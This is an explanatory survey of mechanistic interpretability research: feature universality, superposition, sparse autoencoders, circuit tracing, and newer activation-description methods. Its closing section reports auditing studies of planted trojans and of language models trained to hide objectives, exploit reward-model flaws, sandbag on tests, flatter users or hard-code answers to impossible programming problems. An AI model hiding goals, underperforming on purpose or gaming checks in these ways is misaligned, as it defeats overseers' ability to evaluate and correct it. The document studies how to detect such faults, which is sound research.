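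### Do different networks learn the same features?

The value of studying one network closely depends partly on the universality claim. Olah and colleagues imagined that if the claim was true in its strongest form, researchers could create a "periodic table of visual features". If it was mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these didn't change every year.

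Olah and colleagues described their evidence that different networks learn the same features as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but this doesn't prove that the features are the same, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also be highly correlated. Cammarata and colleagues planned three articles on curve neurons, the last comparing models, but Distill lists only the first two in the thread.

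In the online discussion, one reader who had not yet read the essay doubted that its claims would hold for residual networks. These networks can have very many blocks of layers, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The reader thought this looked more like a gradual "massaging" of the data than a series of steps people could follow.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) provides a partial answer. The neurons it describes respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected such a feature, but they found 15 of these neurons in InceptionV1. They found similar ones in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, a residual network, between 29 and 33 percent of the way through each. In the three other networks whose weights they analyzed, including ResNetV2-50,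 the detectors were built in the same way, from one component for fine detail and one for smooth areas. This supports universality for a circuit as well as a feature. But these detectors are in an early layer, and the reader's doubt applies most to the long series of blocks that follows.

A much larger comparison gives a mixed picture. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, ran 22,248 pictures of objects through 162 models. From the layer before each model's output, they worked out which pictures the model treats as similar, and summarized this in 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list w of how strongly it applies to every picture. They paired each dimension with its counterpart w′ in every other model and calculated

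universality = average of cos²(w, w′) over the other 161 models

After correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the analysis on the same model typically agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and largely model-specific ones.

The dimensions that models shared were much easier to understand. People who looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension found no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Yet both kinds contributed about equally to a model's overall pattern of similarities. Researchers who concentrate on features that recur across models may therefore be choosing the ones that are easiest to interpret, but an auditor also has to deal with features found in only one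 model.

Whether language models learn the same features and circuits seems to depend on what researchers compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which models use similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. It finds support for the weak version in features and circuits that recur across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes neurons with consistent meanings in independently trained copies of one language model, though early studies had found few direct matches between neurons. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), features from different training runs match only after a rotation, so the networks learn the same features but represent them with different combinations of neurons. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code and found circuits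 for the same concepts, but in different layers and organized differently. With only two models, it could not determine what caused the differences.

These results fit the middle case Olah and colleagues had considered, in which some lessons carry over to a new model and researchers have to learn others from scratch. A list of features may carry over better than a description of where they are and how they connect.

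Olah and colleagues also thought the universality claim might extend to brains. They wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for this if researchers discovered a feature in an artificial network and then found it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the extent to which artificial and biological networks correspond is still controversial.

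In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar to the suggested feature. They recorded neurons in 14 mice looking at photographs and trained artificial networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that were as different as possible but should all activate it strongly, much like feature visualization with a diversity term. When they showed the mice these images, the 500 neurons they tested responded on average 75 percent as strongly as they did to their single best image. The networks had predicted 85 percent.

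For many of the mouse neurons, the images had two parts. One part contained a texture that could shift without weakening the response, and the other contained a fixed pattern with less fine detail. The division tended to follow the boundaries of objects in photographs. Ding and colleagues found these neurons in a broad search rather than by testing a prediction from InceptionV1, and the neurons don't exactly match that model's detectors. For the mouse neurons, the coarser part has to be one particular pattern, while the InceptionV1 detectors respond to smooth areas in general.

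## Has later work found the units and the algorithms?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues could not separate the features that a polysemantic neuron mixes together, and their circuits explained small parts of a network but no important behavior. Most researchers in the field have since worked on these two problems in language models, where neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds to its numbers. A layer usually has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time and consists of neurons like those in InceptionV1.

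### Why a layer can hold more features than neurons

Superposition relies on nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random directions are typically only about 2.5 degrees from a right angle. A network could therefore give each of many thousands of features its own direction. However, the features would interfere with each other, because an active feature makes every feature not quite perpendicular to it look slightly more or less active.

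To find out when a network accepts this cost, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company that Olah co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Each network squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup> h + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, W<sup>T</sup> is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to important features. In the data, each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

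The network had five features to store and room for only two numbers, and it stored more of the features when they were rarer. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

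In a regular pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and every constant is −0.31, the network rebuilds features of strength 1 as follows:

| Features present | Totals for features 1 to 5 | Output after the constant and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
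| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it slightly too weakly, which longer directions would correct. When two neighboring features are present, it recovers both perfectly. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, it misses both and outputs feature 2, which was absent. If each feature is independently present in 10 percent of inputs, then in about 4 percent of inputs exactly two features are present and they are not neighbors, so the network can represent three extra features with only an occasional bad mistake.

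The ReLU is essential to this. Without one, positive and negative interference do equal damage, and a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, negative interference does no harm as long as only one feature is present, and adding a negative constant can also remove small positive interference.

Elhage and colleagues also found that as features become rarer, a feature the network had ignored suddenly gets a direction that it shares with others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found a similar pattern in toy models with 1,000 features. Nearly every feature had a direction of length close to 0 or 1, and the frequent features were better represented.

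These experiments show that superposition can happen and why. They are weaker evidence about large models, because the researchers chose data with the properties they thought real features have, and said it was "very unclear" what would carry over. Real features also occur together much more often than the independent ones in this example.

### Sparse autoencoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic spent a long time trying the simplest remedy, training networks without superposition, and gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still had several meanings.

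Training can favor a neuron that responds to two features over one that responds to only one. Suppose four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its average error is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

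That left the option of separating the features after training. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and rewrites them as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, and f<sub>i</sub>, which is never negative, is how active the feature is. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimize the average of

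loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f<sub>i</sub> ‖d<sub>i</sub>‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, which pushes the dictionary to account for everything in the layer. The second term penalizes every active feature, so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖d<sub>i</sub>‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making its directions long and its feature activations small.

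Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations of 1 and 1, and the dictionary contains one direction for each neuron and a diagonal one, all of length 1. The two neuron directions together reproduce the activations exactly with a penalty of 2λ, while the diagonal alone does so with a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore tends to use the diagonal, which is what a researcher would want if the two neurons together represent one feature.

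The penalty also makes activations too small. The loss is lowest when the diagonal feature's activation is 1.41 − λ/2, slightly less than the correct value of 1.41. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues thought it significantly harmed their autoencoders.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of its activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

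One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English, so someone studying only neurons would have missed the feature. When the researchers removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. They also found a very similar feature in a second model trained from a different random start.

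They had chosen this example because it was easy to check. To test typical features, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if people look just at its strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

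They also ran a check much like the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. They trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and it found mostly features for single tokens and others that made little sense. The richer features therefore depend on what the model learned, not only on the text.

This was an advance, because a year earlier nobody had a general way to find units better than neurons. But it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many of the features were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had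 trained only on text, and others each responded to a single concept in several languages.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained. Adding more features did not automatically help, since 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

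Another way to measure what is missing is to let the model run on the reconstructed activations. Bricken and colleagues did this with their one-layer model and calculated how much of the layer's contribution survived:

share recovered = 1 − (extra loss with the reconstruction / extra loss with the layer removed)

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79 percent, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent. The researchers warned against reading too much into these numbers, because each further percentage point probably requires many more features than the last.

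Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the text. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They thought they might have found orders of magnitude too few features, and that finding all of them this way would take more computing power than training the model had. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048 in Christiano's example.

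It is also unclear whether a dictionary contains the right units. Features split into several as dictionaries get larger. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues suspected that an ideal set of very specific features exists, and that a small dictionary summarizes it. If so, splitting is harmless, and researchers can choose how much detail they want. But nobody has found where splitting stops.

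A feature can also miss some cases. The feature for Arabic script was inactive on some examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic-script feature was active on exactly those examples. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a more troublesome version of this, which they named absorption. A dictionary may have a feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Because "short" always begins with S, the autoencoder can avoid the penalty for a second active feature by leaving the general one off for that word. The general feature then works on nearly all words that begin with S but fails on a few, for no reason visible to someone relying on it.

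The loss function rewards absorption and does not penalize splitting, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better units. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective standard to aim for. They wanted interpretability, but their formula measured error and sparsity.

More fundamentally, some features may not be single directions. One example, from Fel and colleagues in 2026, is a closed loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1. An autoencoder would split such a loop into many separate features, and a larger dictionary would split it more finely.

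### The comparison with linear probes

If sparse autoencoders find the units a model really uses, those units should be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests of a different kind from those in the training data. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction from labeled examples. Kim and colleagues used the same method in 2017 to find their direction for "striped".

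The autoencoder features did worse than the linear probes, which also needed much less compute. Partly because of this, the team stopped giving priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result on a wider range of tasks. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labeled data, but simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same work, they added that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an autoencoder's usefulness. Newer designs had reduced the error without making the features consistently better for these tasks.

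These results are a serious setback for autoencoders as detectors, but all the tests used concepts that somebody had already chosen and labeled. Templeton and colleagues had argued that a dictionary is most valuable for finding concepts nobody has thought of, because it finds them without anyone naming them first. The negative results do not refute that argument, but they remove much of the evidence that the dictionary's features are the model's own units, since the model's own units should have been hard to beat as detectors.

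Anthropic has continued to work on the method. The May edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behavior. This suggests that a feature's connections matter as well as what activates it. The June edition describes a new "turn-averaged" kind of sparse autoencoder.

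### A network that adds on a clock

Work on algorithms began with much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network turned out to use trigonometry. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the points for a and b with the identity

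cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score close to

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the expression in brackets is 113, a full turn of the clock, so every cosine is 1. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would also score above 0.99. The network used five values, and no wrong answer scores above 0.99 on all five.

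Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in the weights and activations and then tested it. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing all the others did no harm. This is probably the closest anyone has come to meeting Olah's challenge to fully understand one network. But the network does only one kind of sum, and the researchers could write down the correct answer for every possible input. The features were also circles, which each need two directions, so this result doesn't support the idea that one direction is always the right unit.

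### Finding the other name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues looked for an algorithm in a real language model, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model nearly always completes with "Mary".

Their units were attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer that each decide which earlier tokens to copy from. GPT-2 small has 144. The researchers found 26 that do most of the work, in three main steps:

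1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others pass this on to the end of the sentence and suppress attention to "John".
3. The last group copies the name that remains, "Mary", to the output.

They judged this circuit by three standards. It should do the task about as well as the whole model, include everything that matters, and contain only heads that are needed. When they replaced the activity of all other heads with average values, the circuit preserved 87 percent of the difference between the scores for the two names. It did less well on the second standard. When they disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that had been doing little began copying it instead. Removing one part at a time can therefore make an important part look unnecessary.

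This circuit was a large step beyond curve detectors because it explains something the whole model does, but it covers only one kind of sentence. The same heads do other things in other sentences, and knowing that a head copies names is not enough to work out what else it copies.

### Tracing circuits through features

Anthropic combined the two lines of work in 2025 by looking for circuits made of dictionary features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and approximate what the MLPs of that layer and all later ones add to it. These features can replace the MLPs, whereas the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder describe a layer's activations but not how the layer computes them. The researchers trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and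 up to 30 million for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The result is a replacement model, which Goh had proposed as the test of a faithful explanation. The largest one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The researchers had left out very easy tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, and tokens that it predicted incorrectly. Even so, this level of agreement is far from Goh's standard.

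To study a particular prompt, they therefore made a second, local replacement. They added the missing part of each MLP's output back as an "error node" and fixed the attention patterns at the values the original model had produced. The local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of these unexplained corrections, and it may still reach that output in a different way.

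With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

This resembles the attribution formula in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which was an approximation in most layers. Here it is exact for the replacement because the researchers hold constant everything that would make it inexact. The influences on a feature, including those of the error nodes, add up to its value before the final threshold.

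A short prompt can produce millions of these influences. A program removes the least important ones, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the explained behavior. People then group similar features and name the groups. In one example, the prompt gave the name of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" and the N of its acronym, and the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym. In the diagram, a path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying its first letter in the right position, to a feature for saying "DAG".

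The word "National" seems to have almost no effect in this diagram. The researchers suspected that it mainly affects where the model attends. Their method took attention patterns as given, so the diagrams show what information attention moved but not why it moved there. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

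The replacement might work differently from the original model, so the researchers checked their diagrams by changing features in the original. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The changes generally had the effects the diagrams predicted, with some deviations.

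The companion paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even in those cases, the researchers thought they had found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The prompts were mostly short, and the team had chosen them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the long documents and conversations that people use these models for.

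### Models built to be easier to trace

Anthropic had abandoned the option of limiting how many neurons could be active. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took up a variant of it in the 2025 weight-sparse transformers mentioned in the first section, limiting the number of nonzero weights instead.

They then gave the models simple coding tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, and removed every part of the model that a task did not need. The part that remained for the quotation mark task was small enough to draw. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

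At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary ones. This is good evidence that part of the complexity in ordinary models comes from how people train them, not from the tasks themselves. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so for now they are more useful for research than as products. The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that findings in the first might help explain the second, but this work was at an early stage.

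### Describing activations in words

In 2026 the most striking advances came from methods that abandon the fixed dictionary. Researchers had already trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, as in *LatentQA*. This training requires examples with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the most interesting questions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain a model's activations in text, using two copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic explains in its summary that nobody can check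 a description directly against what an activation means, so the researchers check whether the description contains enough information to recover the activation.

They measured success as

share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

Initial training of the two copies on summaries of the text that had produced the activations brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had reached at least 0.65, but on a different model and layer, so comparing the numbers does not establish which method captures more.

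The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers kept the text readable by starting from summaries and penalizing large departures from the original writing style, and the descriptions became more informative during training. But the descriptions also contain false statements. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes.

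One experiment tested whether the descriptions have anything to do with what the model does next. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, the same first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference to change the model's activation:

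change = reconstruction from the edited text − reconstruction from the original text

With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention worked about half the time, and some poems were garbled. This shows that the description had identified something the model uses, but was incomplete or slightly misplaced.

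Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method in audits of new models before release, where a readable hint can be valuable even if a person has to confirm it. The method is weak as an account of how a network works, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are themselves large language models, and nobody can trace how they arrive at a description. The descriptions indicate what an activation may contain but don't explain the computation that produced it, whereas Olah's readable code would have replaced the network's weights with something people could check line by line.

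### The words a model is ready to say

A paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asks which of a model's many features take part in deliberate reasoning. It introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream h would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

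J = average of (change in the final layer / change in h)

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt would show only how the model uses the activation in that context.

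The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lists as it counted. Only a few such words are strongly active at once, and most of the model's features are outside the set.

The researchers then suppressed this set, which they call the J-space. According to Anthropic, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but could no longer do more complex reasoning. The model can also use the same content in the J-space for different purposes. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent.

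If these results hold for other models, they make coverage more manageable for some purposes. Someone who wants to follow a model's deliberate reasoning might need to watch a small set of words rather than tens of millions of features. An outside article, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model, a first step towards checking whether the results hold more widely.

However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers. The paper describes the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the underlying structure. The lens is also least informative about the automatic processing outside the J-space, which includes most of what a language model does.

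## Can interpretability find a fault that nobody has pointed out?

Testers usually look for faults that somebody has already thought of. *Interpretability*, which Olah wrote in 2021 for a funder's call for research proposals, therefore divides safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can anticipate a known problem or see it in the model's behavior, so testing should catch it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thinks to test for, and Olah wanted auditors to find such problems by reading networks the way engineers read code.

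Olah's evidence that this could work came from the vision model CLIP. Researchers who looked through its neurons found some related to religion, mental health, disability and pregnancy. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. People who test for bias mostly check race and gender, so they might have missed some of this. A neuron for pregnancy gives an auditor something to check, but it doesn't show that the model treats pregnant people unfairly.

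As with the noodles in the activation atlas, nobody knows how much else the researchers missed, so auditing games use planted faults. Hubinger, writing as evhub, reported Olah's hope that auditors who could reliably win such games would also be better at catching real problems. Researchers have since tested whether auditors can reliably win and whether winning makes them better at catching real problems.

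### Trojans in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted fault that makes a network give a wrong output when a particular trigger is present. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it further on some pictures with false labels. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. A fork made the network answer "cicada" about 31 percent of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an accuracy test would have given little warning.

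The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did, which recalls Adebayo and colleagues' findings about saliency maps. A real audit would be even harder, since nobody would have a picture with the trigger in it.

They then tried nine methods that produce images of whatever makes the network choose a given class. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best method they were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. If p is the share of answers from people who recognized the trigger, and everyone else guessed at random, then

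p + (1 − p) / 8 = 0.49

which makes p about 42 percent. No method worked for the styles.

Feature visualization with the 2017 Fourier representation did not convincingly succeed. The researchers also visualized the inner neurons that most raised the affected class's score, but this helped less than visualizing the class itself. They suggested that a network usually uses many neurons together to recognize a trigger, and that pictures of single neurons mostly show other things.

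In some ways this task was easier than an audit, because the methods were aimed at the right class and the right answer was among the options. But the participants were lay people with ten pictures each, and a researcher with several weeks and access to the model's weights might have done better.

A competition the following year came closer to an auditing game. The same network contained four more trojans, whose triggers the organizers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on five entries, which could use any means to guess the triggers. Two entries found all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only one. Entrants had no list of options to choose from, so this is good evidence that interpretability tools can identify some planted faults in image classifiers.

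One of the two winning entries, by Angus Nicolson, adapted Kim and colleagues' concept test so that it needs only a word instead of a collection of pictures. A language model supplied a long list of words related to the ImageNet classes. For each word, the method compared the suspect network with an ordinary one:

suspicion = sensitivity in the suspect network − sensitivity in the ordinary network

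The user therefore no longer has to think of the concept first, but needs an ordinary network for comparison. The other winning entry also used differences between the two networks. An auditor can make this comparison when somebody has tampered with a known model, but if the fault arose during the model's original training, there may be no sound version to compare it with.

### Teams of auditors and language models

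In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and then to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

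The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioral attacks on the model, and searches of its training data. The data helped them considerably, because Marks and colleagues had taught the model its objective partly through documents that described it. The game shows that people with full access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that they needed to look inside the network, because the one team without the weights also lacked the data.

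All four teams also knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example so that a model seems too weak to be dangerous. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

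The game was run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organization FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they underperformed on some tests on purpose, and three were sound but had odd, harmless habits. A blue team of similar size had to tell them apart. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, about as many as it would have by tossing a coin.

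Linear probes for deception, which look inside the model, correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests. Reading transcripts was much less effective. But the probes also flagged harmless behavior, and the blue team found it hard to tell when to trust them. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question was the most effective method. It restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model, so a developer could remove the fault without understanding it. However, it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which made it less useful for detecting sandbagging.

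False alarms would matter even more outside the game, where most models are presumably sound. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 models in 1,000 have a serious fault, and that a tool flags 90 percent of the faulty models and 20 percent of the sound ones. It will flag 9 faulty models and 198 sound ones, so only one alarm in 23 will be correct. Developers may start to ignore the alarms if nearly all of them are false.

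The game involved only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to give an error rate for any method. The red team had also trained its models specifically to escape detection, as a dishonest developer would, but a fault that arises by accident may be easier to find. After the game, the researchers tried further methods, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

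### Automated auditors

Games between people are expensive, and nobody can play the same one twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues gave the auditor's job to an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviors include flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained the models on either examples of a behavior or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train them not to confess. This gave four versions of each behavior and 56 models in all.

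The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model under investigation. In most runs it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
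| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the model to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, not its activations. Interpretability tools helped most when the researchers had planted the behavior through documents and used the weaker training against confession. For those models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 percent with chat alone to 46.9 percent. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four points. When the researchers had planted the behavior through examples and used the stronger training, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

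One case shows how an interpretability tool can lead an auditor to a fault. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the auditing agent found one version of this behavior in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the behavior in eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. However, it found the behavior in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that used helper models.

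In another case, the autoencoder produced the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. The planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. One of the features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed up on that feature, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way they package a tool will matter less as agents improve. Even so, when a tool produces a long list of true but loosely related concepts, the auditor still has to do most of the work.

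### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault gives researchers a known answer, but planting it may make it easier to find. Casper and colleagues warned that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than ordinary debugging. Similarly, training a language model on one narrow behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, even on prompts unrelated to that behavior.

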